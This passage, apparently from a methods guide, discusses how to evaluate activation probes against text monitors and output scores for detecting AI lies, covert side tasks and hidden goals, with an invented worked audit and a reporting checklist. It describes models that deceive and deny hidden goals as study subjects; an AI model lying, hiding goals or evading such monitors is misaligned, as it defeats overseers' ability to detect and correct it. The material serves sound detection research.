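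Softmax can also mislead when the output may be strategically false. A model can give a deliberate lie a high probability, so a high probability is no evidence that the output is true. The usual substitute is a text classifier or language-model monitor given the same transcript. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared such monitors with probes on agents secretly pursuing a second task. On two benchmarks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. For the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe's detection rate for harmful steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a leading text monitor's.

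These results make a good case for probes as detectors, but two features of the comparison limit what they show about activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the 1% thresholds using the test data. They also trained the probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts, while the text monitors were prompted general-purpose language models. A text classifier trained on the same transcripts would show how much of the probes' lead came from the training data.

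Sometimes a transcript doesn't contain enough information to tell whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it, so the same denial was false from one model and true from another. A text classifier can do no better than chance on that denial without information about which model wrote it. The researchers instead asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, and subtracted the log-probability of a denial from that of an admission. Across eight models, this output score had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their probe. An output score from a follow-up question can therefore be a strong control even when the model lies.

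### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A language model answers 2,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a statement is true, and a researcher trains a linear probe on other questions to predict the correct answer.

| Readout | Accuracy | Label AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 71.0% | – |
| Logit margin, fitted threshold | 79.5% | 0.845 |
| Classifier on several output scores | – | 0.850 |
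| Linear probe | 81.0% | 0.862 |

The probe gets 1,620 questions right and the model gets 1,420. This 10-point accuracy gap exceeds the researcher's 5-point validity threshold, so the model's raw answers can't serve as the baseline until the researcher finds out why they are so much worse.

Most of the gap comes from the threshold. Fitting the threshold on separate data raises the model's score to 1,590, which recovers 170 of the 200 questions without using hidden states. The remaining accuracy gap is 1.5 points.

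The probe's label AUROC is 0.017 higher than the margin's, but only 0.012 higher than that of a stronger baseline, a classifier fitted to several output scores. A paired bootstrap gives a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.027 for the 0.012 difference. Before the experiment, the researcher had set 0.020 as the smallest difference that would matter. The interval includes both zero and 0.020, so the result is undetermined.

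An overstated version of the finding would be:

> The model knows far more than it says. A simple probe recovers correct answers that its output conceals, improving accuracy by 10 points.

The evidence supports this version:

> The probe was 10.0 points more accurate than the model's answers, but a threshold fitted on separate data recovered 8.5 of those points. The probe's label AUROC was 0.012 higher than that of a classifier fitted to output scores (95% interval −0.003 to 0.027). This difference is too uncertain to show whether the probe has an advantage, or whether any advantage reaches the preset minimum of 0.020.

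Writing that the hidden states add nothing would be just as wrong, because the interval includes advantages of up to 0.027 and the researcher hasn't tested whether adding the probe's score to the output scores improves prediction. A new test with slightly more than 7,000 questions could show whether the probe has an advantage large enough to matter. If the difference were again 0.012, its interval would run from about 0.004 to just under 0.020, and the advantage would be real but too small to matter.

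### What a paper should report

| Item | What to state | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Whether they describe the input or the model's own success, and who or what assigned them | All |
| Output baselines | Every score tried, its prompt and temperature, the labels used to fit it, and how the researcher chose the strongest | Hidden knowledge, better calibration, useful monitor |
| Validity checks | The limits set in advance, the results, and what happened after any failure | Any win over softmax |
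| Accuracy | The model's free answer, forced choice, margin with a fitted threshold, and probe, all on the same items | Any accuracy gap |
| Discrimination | The kind of AUROC, the paired difference and its interval, the unit of resampling, variation between training runs, and the smallest difference of interest | Hidden knowledge |
| Incremental value | Held-out performance of the output scores with and without the readout | Hidden knowledge, useful monitor |
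| Alarms | What counts as one case, the source of the threshold, and the actual false-alarm and detection rates with and without the probe | Useful monitor |
| Calibration | Errors after fitting both scores on the same data, a Brier score or log loss, and separate results for each data set | Better calibration |
| Cost and timing | The extra computation for each method and the earliest point at which it gives a score | Cheaper or earlier |
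| Text baseline | A classifier trained on the same transcripts and labels as the probe | Hidden knowledge, and any case where softmax doesn't fit |
| New data | Results with the layer, weights and threshold left unchanged | Any claim beyond the original data set |
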